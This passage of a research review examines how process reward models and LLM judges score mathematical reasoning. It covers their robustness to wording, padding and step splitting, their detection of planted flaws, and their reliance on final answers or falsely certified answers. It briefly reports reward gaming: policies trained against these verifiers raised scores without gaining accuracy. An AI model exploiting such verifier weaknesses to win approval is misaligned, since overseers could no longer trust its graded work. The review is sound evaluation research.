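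These may be naming errors, or the team may have used private or converted versions. A mix-up could also explain why the RLHFlow model's scores correlated so weakly with correctness (0.10) even before any edit. Until someone clears this up, the results for Math-Shepherd and Qwen deserve the most weight.

### Confident wording

Shihab and colleagues began every step with a phrase chosen at random from a list of seven, such as "Clearly", "Trivially" or "By a well-known result". The effects were small, with correlation losses of 0.002 to 0.020 and a highest inflation rate of 13.9%, for Qwen's PRM. This suggests that confident phrases don't raise a PRM's score much. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because some of the phrases make claims of their own. "By definition, 36 − 8 = 28" gives the wrong reason for a true result, so a strict verifier might score the step lower, which would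 offset any increase from the confident wording.

It would be more informative to know whether adding "clearly" to a false step makes a verifier more likely to accept it. *PRMBench* includes a category of confidently stated errors, but it has no neutral versions of the same errors for comparison.

For critique models, the best evidence comes from studies of language models as judges of whole answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added words of certainty or doubt to answers and had models choose between paired answers. The added words affected every judge. When comparing how well answers followed instructions, judges tended to prefer neutral wording to wording that expressed certainty. More capable judges were less affected.

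Assertive wording had the opposite effect in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), a study of summaries. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases with the same content, before and after one of each pair was rewritten in a more assertive tone. The rewritten summary's share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Padding one summary with redundant text had about as large an effect. But the study's measure counts any shift away from the edited summary as zero, so it could not have shown a penalty for assertive wording. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

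The effect of assertive wording depended on how the judge reached its verdict. When the prompt told judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing, the effect grew to between 8 and 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that assertive text does well on criteria like fluency. When judges had to write notes quoting the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone, the effect shrank to 2 points or less. Assertive wording might also have less effect on a critique model that quotes the disputed line and redoes the calculation before giving a verdict.

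None of this shows that confident wording would mislead a critique model about a particular step. Tone can easily decide between two paraphrased summaries because they are about equally good. It probably matters less when the model can work out the right answer, as with a subtraction. The critic in the experiment by Shihab and colleagues lost only 0.006 in correlation when they added confident phrases, but it also judged whole solutions rather than individual steps.

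### Layout and step boundaries

No published experiment seems to have compared a verifier's step scores before and after rewriting a solution in different notation or removing its headings and bold type. Some reward systems score formatting deliberately. *StructReward*, for instance, has a separate reward for numbering the steps consecutively and giving the final answer in its own place. A developer who adds such a reward to a correctness score should expect the total to change with layout.

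The more serious problem may be how software divides a solution into steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* calls the definition of a step a "frequently overlooked" issue and notes that most systems split the text at line breaks or other fixed markers. Skywork's example code, which splits at line breaks, includes two correct solutions to a problem about selling ducks' eggs. They use the same arithmetic, but one has 21 lines and the other 16. Six of the 21 lines contain only a bracket that opens or closes a displayed equation.

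If each line counts as a step, those six brackets contribute more than a quarter of the average score, although they contain no reasoning about the eggs. The formula for inserted steps applies to them as it does to restatements. Putting the equations inline would remove six scores from the average without changing a word of the argument. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect in practice. It would be easy to test, because a program can move line breaks without risk of altering the mathematics.

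### Why rewording barely moved scores in one experiment

Tiwari and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter PRMs from Qwen and Skywork. Rewording steps, or making them wordier or terser, lowered average scores by only 0.01 to 0.04. Qwen's PRM also appears in the other two experiments, so it is the best case for comparison.

| Experiment | Edit | Score for the solution | Result for Qwen's PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
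| Tiwari and colleagues | Steps made wordier | Minimum | Average score fell by 0.01 |
| Shihab and colleagues | Restatements inserted as new steps | Mean | Score rose by over 10% in 47.6% of solutions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Steps repeated or made wordier | Minimum | Chosen solutions averaged 595 tokens on MATH500, and 331 after correction |

The results of Tiwari and Shihab are compatible. Tiwari and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and used the minimum step score, so restating could not dilute a bad score. They also reordered text only within a step. The two teams measured change differently. If a faulty solution's score rises from 0.20 to 0.23, Shihab and colleagues count it as inflated, but the rise counts as only 0.03 in an average of score changes.

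The conflict with Zheng and colleagues' result is harder to explain, since both teams kept the number of steps the same and used the minimum step score. Selecting the highest-scoring solution exaggerates small differences. If a PRM gives a solution 0.970 and its longer copy 0.971, this method picks the copy every time, even though the scores are practically the same. A tiny bias could therefore produce a large difference in length, but this doesn't explain the direction, because extra words slightly lowered scores in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test exact repetition, which may work differently from wordier phrasing. They also discarded rewrites that failed an automatic equivalence check, whereas Zheng and colleagues only checked a sample.

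A shift of a few hundredths in score can decide which of two similar solutions is chosen in best-of-16 selection. It matters less for locating errors, because with a cutoff of 0.5, raising a false step's score by 0.03 changes the verdict only if the original score was between 0.47 and 0.50. None of the three teams reports how often a style edit raises a false step's score above the cutoff.

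## Whether scores fall when only the reasoning breaks

Ignoring style is a strength in a verifier only if its scores also fall when the reasoning breaks, so Tiwari and colleagues tested the PRMs from Qwen and Skywork for both behaviors.

### Eight edits to *ProcessBench* solutions

They had GPT-4o edit solutions from *ProcessBench* in eight ways and named the result PRM-BiasBench. Four of the edits change only the wording. The other four are supposed to make the solution wrong or unsupported:

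- **Changed numbers.** Jeff's work is 3 miles away in the original question and 8 miles away in the edited one, but the solution still uses 3.
- **False assumption.** A step gains a clause such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20".
- **Swapped question.** The solution about Jeff's walk now follows a question about the length of a red rope.
- **Removed question.** The PRM sees only the solution.

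A solution's score is its lowest step score for Qwen's PRM and its last step score for Skywork's. The table gives the average change in that score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made terser | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
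| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Swapped question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Removed question | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

GPT-4o also checked that each style edit kept the same calculations and logic, and that each damaging edit contained the intended flaw. The team then inspected by hand every pair whose score had moved by more than 0.5. Style edits that moved the score a lot were thus rechecked and could be thrown out, but planted flaws that hardly moved it were not rechecked, even if they were harmless. The procedure may therefore make the PRMs look slightly steadier under style edits, and slightly worse at noticing flaws, than they are.

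The original solutions were probably mostly sound, at least for the edit that lowered scores by an average of 0.85. Scores run from 0 to 1, so those originals must have averaged at least 0.85. About two thirds of *ProcessBench* solutions contain an error, and Qwen's PRM is too good at finding errors to score the whole set that highly. If the style edits started from the same solutions, polish had little room to raise their scores. In that case, the small style effects are good evidence that rewording doesn't lower a sound solution's score, but weak evidence about whether polish can raise a faulty solution's score.

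### Whether the PRMs only detect fluency

Changing a number in the question leaves the solution as fluent as before, so a pure "fluency detector" would hardly change its score. After this edit, the score from Qwen's PRM fell by 0.85, about 28 times the largest effect of any style edit on that PRM. For Skywork's PRM the ratio is about 11. The smallest change in Skywork's score from a damaging edit, 0.15 for a false assumption, is still almost four times the largest change from a style edit. These results contradict Tiwari and colleagues' description of PRMs as fluency detectors. Their better evidence for that description comes from training models against PRMs, which raised the scores without making the answers more accurate.

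The PRMs react unevenly, though. Qwen's PRM penalized solutions far more when the question's numbers were changed than when the whole question was swapped for an unrelated one, even though a solution about Jeff's walk cannot answer a question about rope. A likely reason is that the changed numbers directly contradict the solution, since the question gives 8 miles and the solution uses 3. The rope question gives no distance for Jeff's walk, so the solution contradicts nothing in it. This pattern fits the agreement account better than the error account, under which a PRM should reject the solution in both cases.

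The paper contradicts itself about swapped questions. Its text describes Skywork's PRM as reliably penalizing them, with a typical fall of about 0.8, and Qwen's as largely failing to. In the table, Qwen's average fall is the larger one. An unusual spread of scores can't reconcile the two. With a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the largest possible share of solutions whose score fell by 0.8 or more is

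$$\frac{0.25^2}{0.25^2 + (0.80 - 0.20)^2} \approx 0.15.$$

Skywork's figures for swapped and removed questions are also identical, which might be a copying error. According to a figure caption, Qwen's PRM misses false assumptions, but in the table it penalizes them heavily. Until the team corrects this, the swapped-question results can't show which PRM is better. The result for changed numbers is more reliable, since Qwen's PRM penalizes them strongly in both the table and the same caption.

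Some of the gap between the two PRMs on false assumptions probably comes from how their step scores are combined. Suppose step 1 of the correct pen solution began "Assuming the shop has more than 20 boxes" and nothing else changed. The shop has 3 boxes, so the assumption is false, but the solution still ends at seven bags. Qwen's lowest step score would reflect the bad step, but Skywork's last score estimates the chance of a right answer, which an unused assumption doesn't affect. Skywork's small fall is reasonable for a PRM meant to estimate that chance, although it is a miss if the aim is to find errors.

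The false assumption is also the only one of the four edits that changes the solution. The others change or remove the question, and none adds a wrong step such as "36 − 8 = 24". The published results are scores for whole solutions, so they don't show which step lost points. If the question said 20 pens were broken, a good PRM would still accept 3 × 12 = 36 and then give a low score to the step that subtracts 8. A PRM that wrongly rejected step 1 could produce the same fall in the lowest score.

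### What happens without the question

Xu and colleagues had run similar tests a year earlier on PRMs from Skywork and RLHFlow and an outcome reward model from RLHFlow. They removed the question, swapped it, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In other tests, they cut the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They measured how far the score of the last remaining step moved from the original score.

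Removing the question changed scores least. Altering the numbers in the question changed them a lot, especially on grade-school problems, and keeping only the final answer changed them more than any other cut. The team published these results as density plots, which give no averages and don't distinguish rises from falls. The effects on best-of-N selection are easier to interpret. The table shows them as average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems for two of the PRMs.

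| What the PRM sees | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | RLHFlow 8B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| No question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| No first half of the steps | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| No second half of the steps | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Another problem's question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

The RLHFlow column is more informative because its solutions came from a weaker model, so selection helps much more there. Without the question, the PRM still added 6.3 of its usual 8.2 points. With the wrong question, it did slightly worse than no selection. This contrast is why Xu and colleagues think reward models mainly check for agreement.

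One reply is that solutions usually restate their questions. The solution about Jeff begins by explaining that he walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back, and the pen solution contains every number in its problem. A verifier can infer most of the question from text like this, so a steady score doesn't show that it ignores the question when given one. The question should matter most when the solver has misread it, because the solution then restates the wrong problem. The results for grade-school word problems are consistent with this. RLHFlow's PRM raised accuracy from 54.0% to 69.1% with the question but only to 64.6% without it, so the question contributed about 30% of the gain. Xu and colleagues didn't sort the solutions by type of error, so it isn't clear whether misreadings account for that difference.

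Their other results are also consistent with the PRM detecting errors. Changing the numbers in the question makes a correct solution wrong, so its score should fall. When the second half of the steps is removed, the PRM scores the solution before any later mistakes appear, so a PRM that detected errors would often give a different score. Removing the first half leaves a large gap in the argument, but every candidate has the same gap, so the ranking can't show whether the PRM penalizes it.

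The experiments show that these PRMs compare the solution with the question when they have both. Showing that they do no more than this would require errors that don't obviously conflict with the question, such as the misreading in which 8 pens are broken in every box.

### Reviews of damaged research papers

A research paper is a much longer argument, in which results support conclusions and conclusions support the main findings. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) broke these links to test systems that write peer reviews. These systems are a kind of critique model, but their job is to assess the whole paper rather than find one error.

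They took 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences and had GPT-4o-mini make damaged copies, each with one kind of flaw. Some edits altered a result, such as changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 and describing it as slightly lower. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion or inflated a finding, such as changing a claim that a method beat certain earlier systems to one that it beat "all existing models". Harmless copies had changes of voice, spelling or layout, or a few language mistakes. The 391 damaged and 540 harmless copies had similar amounts of changed text. In a hand check, annotators judged that 90% of the damaging edits made the paper less sound, though they often disagreed about individual cases.

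Dycke and Gurevych then compared each copy's review with the review of the original paper. They counted comments on soundness, measured the share of positive statements and recorded the overall score. If a system detected the damage, its reviews should have become more critical after damaging edits than after harmless ones. None of the twelve systems showed a significant difference on any of the three measures.

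To rank the systems, they divided the difference between the two average effects by the spread of the harmless one:

$$z = \frac{|\text{effect of damage} - \text{effect of harmless edits}|}{\text{standard deviation after harmless edits}}$$

Averaged over the three measures, the best system scored 0.126. An artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score got 1.702, so the test can detect a reviewer that catches every flaw. It could easily miss a reviewer that catches only a few, because the reviews varied so much even without a planted flaw. The points made about a harmless copy overlapped with those about the original by only 27% to 57%, depending on the system. Style therefore affected these reviews, but not in a consistent direction. The systems also ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

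Reviewers do catch some of the flaws. In *ProReviewer*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) counted how often reviews of 115 of the damaged papers listed the planted error as a weakness. The rates ranged from 2% to 27%. Their own system, which keeps a log of claims to check as it reads, had the highest rate. The runner-up, at 21%, used a far larger model.

They also examined 150 errors that their system had missed, 50 of each type. About half of the missed changes to results went unreported because the system hadn't compared a number with the relevant table or figure. For conclusions, the log recorded the inconsistency in 44% of the missed cases, but the review listed other problems instead. The system reported 27% of the damaged conclusions, so if the sample is typical, it detected about 59% of them (27% plus 44% of the remaining 73%). The absence of an error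 from the review is therefore poor evidence that the system didn't detect it. The hardest cases reversed a causal claim, turning "A causes B" into "B causes A". Both versions sound plausible, and choosing between them requires working out what the experiment could show.

Detection rates also need a control, since a review of the undamaged paper might contain the same complaint, or the model that grades the reviews might report a match where there is none. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a newer benchmark that plants contradictions in papers, includes such a control. Several grading models judged whether reviews of 26 unmodified papers had detected any of 130 contradictions that those papers didn't contain, so the correct answer was always no.

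### Clashes and gaps

Verifiers seem better at detecting a contradiction between two statements than a statement that lacks support. *PRMBench* allows a direct comparison because Song and colleagues planted both kinds of flaw and tested the same two 7-billion-parameter PRMs on them, step by step.

| Planted flaw | Qwen | Skywork | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 71.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 67.3 | 67.1 | 85.0 |
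| Missing condition | 57.6 | 60.9 | 81.6 |

Qwen scored 14 points lower on missing conditions than on false claims, and Skywork more than 8 points lower, although people found missing conditions only slightly harder. The PRMs' weakness on early errors may explain some of the difference, because the first missing condition comes at step 6.2 on average and the first false claim at step 8.0.

Critique models have similar trouble with gaps. In one competition proof that Pandit and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. The human annotators named the missing case, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 disagreements between GPT-5.4 and a verifier meant solely to check proofs for completeness. GPT-5.4 was right in 13 of them, and in ten of those 13 the verifier had accepted a solution that left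 out an important step. This sample wouldn't include gaps that both models missed.

An unsupported assumption may contradict the problem, as "the shop has more than 20 boxes" does in the pen problem, or merely add something the problem doesn't state, as "the broken pens were all blue" does. This difference might explain an odd pattern in the results of Tiwari and colleagues. When a solution contained a false assumption, many of the scores from Qwen's PRM fell by the full 1.0, but a good number hardly moved. Perhaps the scores fell sharply only when the assumption contradicted the problem. Sorting the edited solutions by whether the assumption contradicts the problem would settle this.

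### Where the score drops

A drop in a solution's score helps a reviewer reject it, but to help locate the error, the drop must come at the right step. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested this with a model that scores every token of a solution. They changed one number or operator in correct solutions to grade-school problems and left the final answer unchanged. They then treated the point where the score fell most sharply as the predicted location of the error.

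Their headline result of 86.1% comes from a version that scores blocks of 15 tokens, where chance alone would give 56%. A stricter test counted a hit only if the score fell most sharply within one token of the edit. Across three models, the hit rate was 48% to 66%, against about 12% by chance, or 0.41 to 0.61 after the correction for guessing used earlier. This is fairly strong evidence that a score can respond to the false calculation itself. If the score had responded only to a later contradiction, such as a 28 appearing after a false 24, the sharpest fall would usually have come later.

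However, the test favored the method in some ways. Fanconi and colleagues had trained it on data that included solutions with deliberately planted errors. Every test solution contained an error and the method always picked a location, so the test could not show whether it would flag errors in correct solutions. The planted errors were all wrong numbers or operators, not missing steps or unsupported assumptions.

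PRMs differ in how they score the steps after an error. In two examples that Zhang and colleagues chose for *Linking Process to Outcome*, their own PRM's score dropped at the first error and stayed low. They compare it with a PRM trained to rank steps, whose scores can become high again after a fatal mistake. With such a PRM, an error could lower the score at its own step without lowering the last score. Tiwari and colleagues used only the last score, so the small fall they measured for false assumptions with Skywork's PRM might have followed a larger drop at the step that contains the assumption.

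A missing step has no score, so the drop should come at the first later step that depends on it. Deleting "36 − 8 = 28" from the pen solution, for example, should lower the score of "28 ÷ 4 = 7", because no earlier step would then produce the 28. None of these experiments tracks step scores around such a deletion.

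## Whether verifiers check the argument or the final answer

A verifier may reject a solution only because its final answer looks wrong. Researchers have measured how much verdicts depend on the answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and changing either the answer or what they tell the verifier about it.

### Showing the verifier the correct answer

Yeadon and colleagues used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution to every question, so the errors are natural. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 separately labelled all of them and defended its labels against objections from GPT-5.5. The physicists and Claude named the same step only about half the time, and the lead author settled their disagreements without seeing which side had proposed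 which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions are sound, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer but wrong reasoning.

Eight language models then looked for the first error in each solution, given different information about the answer. The table shows their average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

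| What the verifier sees | Balanced accuracy | First errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only (answer-blind) | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Also the correct answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Also the correct answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| The known correct answer, but only after an answer-blind verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The rise from 0.637 to 0.796 looks like a large improvement in checking. But a program that only compared final answers would score even higher. It would flag the 83 wrong answers, miss the 24 solutions with wrong reasoning behind a right answer, and accept all 130 sound solutions:

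$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) = 0.888$$

This program would never locate an error, because it doesn't read the steps.

The models' gain in detection came from the solutions with wrong answers. When the models knew the correct answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of these solutions on average, and every model flagged at least 85%. Qwen3-32B, which was barely better than chance without the answer, flagged 96% with it, close to the 99% flagged by Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the test. On the 24 solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, the average share flagged fell from 52% to 44%. With so few solutions, the 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The fall may therefore be noise, but knowing the answer is unlikely to help much on these solutions.

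Most of these 24 errors did little harm. Eight were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes that didn't affect the result. In the other two cases, the solution had no valid argument for its answer. One of them was answering whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. It argued that the amplitude falls and so answered "down", which happens to be right for the frequency too, because the mute adds mass. A verifier that accepts a solution with a repaired slip may be judging the finished argument, which is reasonable even though the instructions asked for the first false step. But the share flagged didn't rise in any of the four groups.

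Knowing the answer helped the models locate errors, though less than it helped them detect faulty solutions. It also made them more likely to flag a step after the real first error, which happened in 35% of faulty solutions, up from 21%. This could happen if the models worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they met.

### Certifying a wrong answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran a paired experiment with seven of the models. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and changed only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct, using either the true answer or the solution's own wrong answer. With the wrong answer, the share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points below the answer-blind level.

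The false certificate also led models to accept solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a model had correctly identified the step containing the error without being given the answer. The models accepted 2 of these solutions when given the true answer and 98 (55%) when given the false one.

The false certificate also misled the stronger models. When given no answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the wrong-answer solutions and Claude Fable 5 flagged 83%. With the false certificate, these rates fell to 27% and 19%, lower than every other model's rate when given no answer.

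The reverse experiment used 50 sound solutions and presented as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of solutions flagged as wrong rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new flags, the model located the error in a step inside the solution rather than in its conclusion, although every step was correct according to the reference labels.

If the certified answer were correct, a solution that reached a different answer would have to contain a wrong step, so flagging the solution is reasonable. But the models also named a specific step as wrong when it was fine. The output format encouraged this by asking for a step number with each error. For a human reviewer, such a flag may be worse than a warning that the answers disagree, because it gives a specific but false diagnosis.

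Yeadon and colleagues themselves say that trusting a reliable answer can be rational, and their own counts show why. Across the whole dataset, 107 of 237 solutions contain an error, or 45%. Among those with the right answer, it is 24 of 154, or 16%. Suppose a model notices a warning sign that is five times as common in faulty solutions as in sound ones. The odds of an error are then

$$\frac{107}{130} \times 5 \approx 4.1 \quad \text{without the answer, and} \quad \frac{24}{130} \times 5 \approx 0.9 \quad \text{if the answer is right.}$$

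These odds correspond to probabilities of 80% and 48%. A model that flags any solution with more than a 50% chance of being faulty should flag the first and accept the second, even though the steps provide the same evidence in both cases.

This defence works for vague suspicions, but less well when the model has identified a false claim, because 36 − 8 is not 24 whatever the final answer is. Some of the 177 correct locations were probably lucky guesses, but it is very unlikely that more than half were. The final answer also didn't completely determine the models' verdicts. When told that a solution they had flagged had the right answer, the models withdrew 41% of their flags on sound solutions but only 19% on solutions with wrong reasoning, after subtracting the withdrawals that came from being asked again.

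False certificates can also arise without an experimenter creating them. Of the 99 physics questions the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective. If a solver reaches the same wrong answer as the key, a verifier with access to the key may approve the faulty solution because the answers match.

### When the verifier has no reference answer

Withholding the reference answer removes this problem, but a verifier can still compare the solution's answer with its steps, or work out the answer itself. Taşaltı and colleagues tested three judge models in this setting as part of an audit of CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. They made four altered versions of each of 720 correctly answered solutions. Each judge assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. The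 table shows the share accepted.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer kept | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The answer's value changed everywhere | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge, but changing the final answer had a large effect on two of them. R1-distill, the judge that the metric's developers specified, accepted most wrong answers even when the reasoning led to a different answer. It also gave split verdicts on 22% of the unedited solutions that received three verdicts.

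V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted solutions more often when the answer's value was changed everywhere than when it was changed only in the final line, even though changing it everywhere damages more of the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues argue that a judge's willingness to forgive an isolated wrong number as a slip therefore can't explain the last two rows.

Their reply shows that agreement between the steps and the answer matters to these two judges. It doesn't show that the changed number in the middle deserved a rejection, since a judge could tolerate slips and still reward agreement. Median solution length was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, and the changed number was drawn at random, so some changes may have landed in attempts that the solver later abandoned. The judges did no better on the fifth set, where solutions were much shorter, so length alone probably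 doesn't explain the results. The judges were told to assess whether the solution was free of reasoning errors, so a strict judge should have rejected at least some of these edits.

The last row is the better evidence that judges miss false steps. In the pen problem, changing the answer's value from 7 to 9 everywhere would produce "28 ÷ 4 = 9 bags" and a final answer of 9, so the steps would agree with the answer but the division would be false. Qwen3.6 accepted 54% of such solutions. It accepted 71% when the new value was within 1% of the old one and 26% when it was more than double. This suggests that the judge relied partly on whether the number looked plausible, since the equation is false in both cases. Another possible reason is that large relative changes usually involve small original values, which appear in many unrelated lines, so replacing them everywhere corrupts more of the solution.

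In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found that weaker LLM judges asked to assess an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when it came with fluent reasoning. Tu, Ni and Bi also question whether a model that can't tell if an answer is right can reliably judge the steps, which is usually harder.

Requiring the judge's approval lowered the share of problems counted as solved by 19.7 percentage points on average when older Qwen2.5 models were the solvers, and by 4.1 points with newer solvers. Taşaltı and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to judges that mostly approve any reasoning that agrees with its answer. The newer models may also reason better, in which case a good judge would reject fewer of their solutions. The planted errors make the first explanation plausible, but they don't show how much of the difference it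 accounts for.

### Judges that do notice a broken step

A similar experiment had quite different results. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle so that it no longer followed from the step before. The remaining steps stayed the same, so the final answers were still correct. Three models from 2025 then looked for the broken step.

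| Judge | Broken solutions flagged | Intact solutions flagged | Right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

These models named the right step in more than half of the broken solutions, so verifiers can detect a false step even when the final answer is correct, at least in solutions with a median of 13 steps. But the models also flagged 40% to 55% of the intact solutions. If false alarms were equally common in broken solutions, then by the correction for guessing used earlier, the planted error itself would account for a flag in about 76% of broken solutions for GPT-4.1, 77% for DeepSeek and 90% for o4-mini.

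Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what the judges were asked. Taşaltı and colleagues asked whether they approved of a whole solution, and the judges approved nearly all those with a correct final answer. Mittal and Arike asked which step was inconsistent, and their judges found fault with many sound solutions. The two studies also introduced different errors. Taşaltı and colleagues changed a random number, while Mittal and Arike had a language model write steps that violated the logic, for instance by swapping an operator or making an unjustified assumption. Nobody seems to have asked both questions about the same edited solutions, which would separate the effect of the question from that of the error type.

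When o4-mini saw only the solution up to the broken step, the steps it correctly rejected contained more mathematical symbols than those it wrongly accepted. The accepted steps used phrases like "just need" and "substitute" unusually often. This may be because an equation like "5! = 120" is easier to check than a sentence about what to do next.

### Right answers with gaps in the reasoning

Sun and colleagues planted flaws in 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems, leaving the final answers correct. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed a premise from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

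All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they did much worse at detecting flawed reasoning in solutions with right answers. OpenAI's o1 detected 25% of these flaws, GPT-5 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and Claude Fable 5 83%. When the answer was also wrong, every model detected at least 97%. On easier problems, 195 people solved 81% and detected 75% of the flaws in solutions with right answers.

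The comparison with wrong-answer solutions exaggerates the role of the final answer, because the two sets of solutions contained different mistakes. The wrong-answer solutions had errors such as bad arithmetic or a wrong formula, which are easier to spot than a missing step. The models detected most circular arguments but did poorly on missing steps, as did people, who scored close to chance on them.

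Some of the supposed failures are also disputable. In one problem, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution states that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without writing 40 − 15. DeepSeek R1 flagged the omission but gave full marks, on the grounds that the solver must have done the subtraction mentally. Many teachers would do the same. Sun and colleagues mentioned "logical leaps" in the grading rules and included a shuffled solution among their examples. One example also skips a subtraction, but the explanation of its low mark mentions only its made-up premises.

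This defence is weaker in formal logic. In a case from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution concluded that a system was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers, but didn't cite the available rule connecting these facts. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

To test the influence of the answer, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised each final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 51% and 87% of the verdicts changed to a rejection, depending on the model. In a second test, the model read the original text, but the researchers replaced its internal activations at the answer with those produced by the wrong answer. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed.

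This is strong evidence that the answer affects the verdict. It doesn't show that the models worked out the correct answer and compared it, because raising the answer by one also makes it inconsistent with the steps before it. Some models do solve the problem first in their written reasoning. But the language model that sorted these transcripts agreed with human readers only about 74% of the time, so the reported frequencies are rough.

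### Why PRMs tolerate some of these errors

Sun and colleagues also tested three PRMs and Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. The four models detected 41.6% to 67.8% of the flaws in solutions with right answers. They caught 74% to 91% of the circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of the missing steps. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM caught the most missing steps, and Sun and colleagues describe its 49% as chance level. A fairer baseline is the 21% of flawless solutions that it flagged. The PRM therefore does respond to missing steps, but it fails to detect about half of them.

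A PRM like Qwen's scores an early step without access to the final answer, so a correct answer can't raise that step's score. Its trouble with missing steps probably has more to do with the kind of flaw than with the correct answer. Results on natural errors from Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Qwen PRMs, support this. They reported separately how often PRMs located the first error in *ProcessBench* solutions with correct answers. The table compares these rates with those for all faulty solutions, on the MATH problems and the harder Omni-MATH problems.

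| PRM and its training labels | MATH, all faulty | MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, all faulty | Omni-MATH, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, continuation labels from *Math-Shepherd* | 18.9% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 48.0% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen 7B, continuation labels confirmed by a judge | 68.0% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 72B, continuation labels confirmed by a judge | 74.2% | 76.6% | 64.8% | 64.5% |

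With human or confirmed labels, the PRM located errors almost equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. With unconfirmed continuation labels, it was about half as good at locating errors in right-answer solutions as in wrong-answer ones on MATH, and on Omni-MATH it located 3 of the 259 errors in right-answer solutions. The original *Math-Shepherd* PRM, however, did worse on right-answer solutions on MATH (12.8% against 18.0%) but not on Omni-MATH (14.7% against 14.2%).

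Hard continuation labels, which count a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, can explain such a gap. If each of $N$ continuations succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a good label is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose the completer recovers from "36 − 8 = 24" a quarter of the time. With eight continuations, the false step gets a good label 90% of the time. With a stronger completer that recovers half the time, it would get a good label more than 99% of the time. Errors that are easy to repair, or that never affect the answer, are therefore likely to be labeled correct in the training data. These are also the errors most likely to appear in solutions with right answers.

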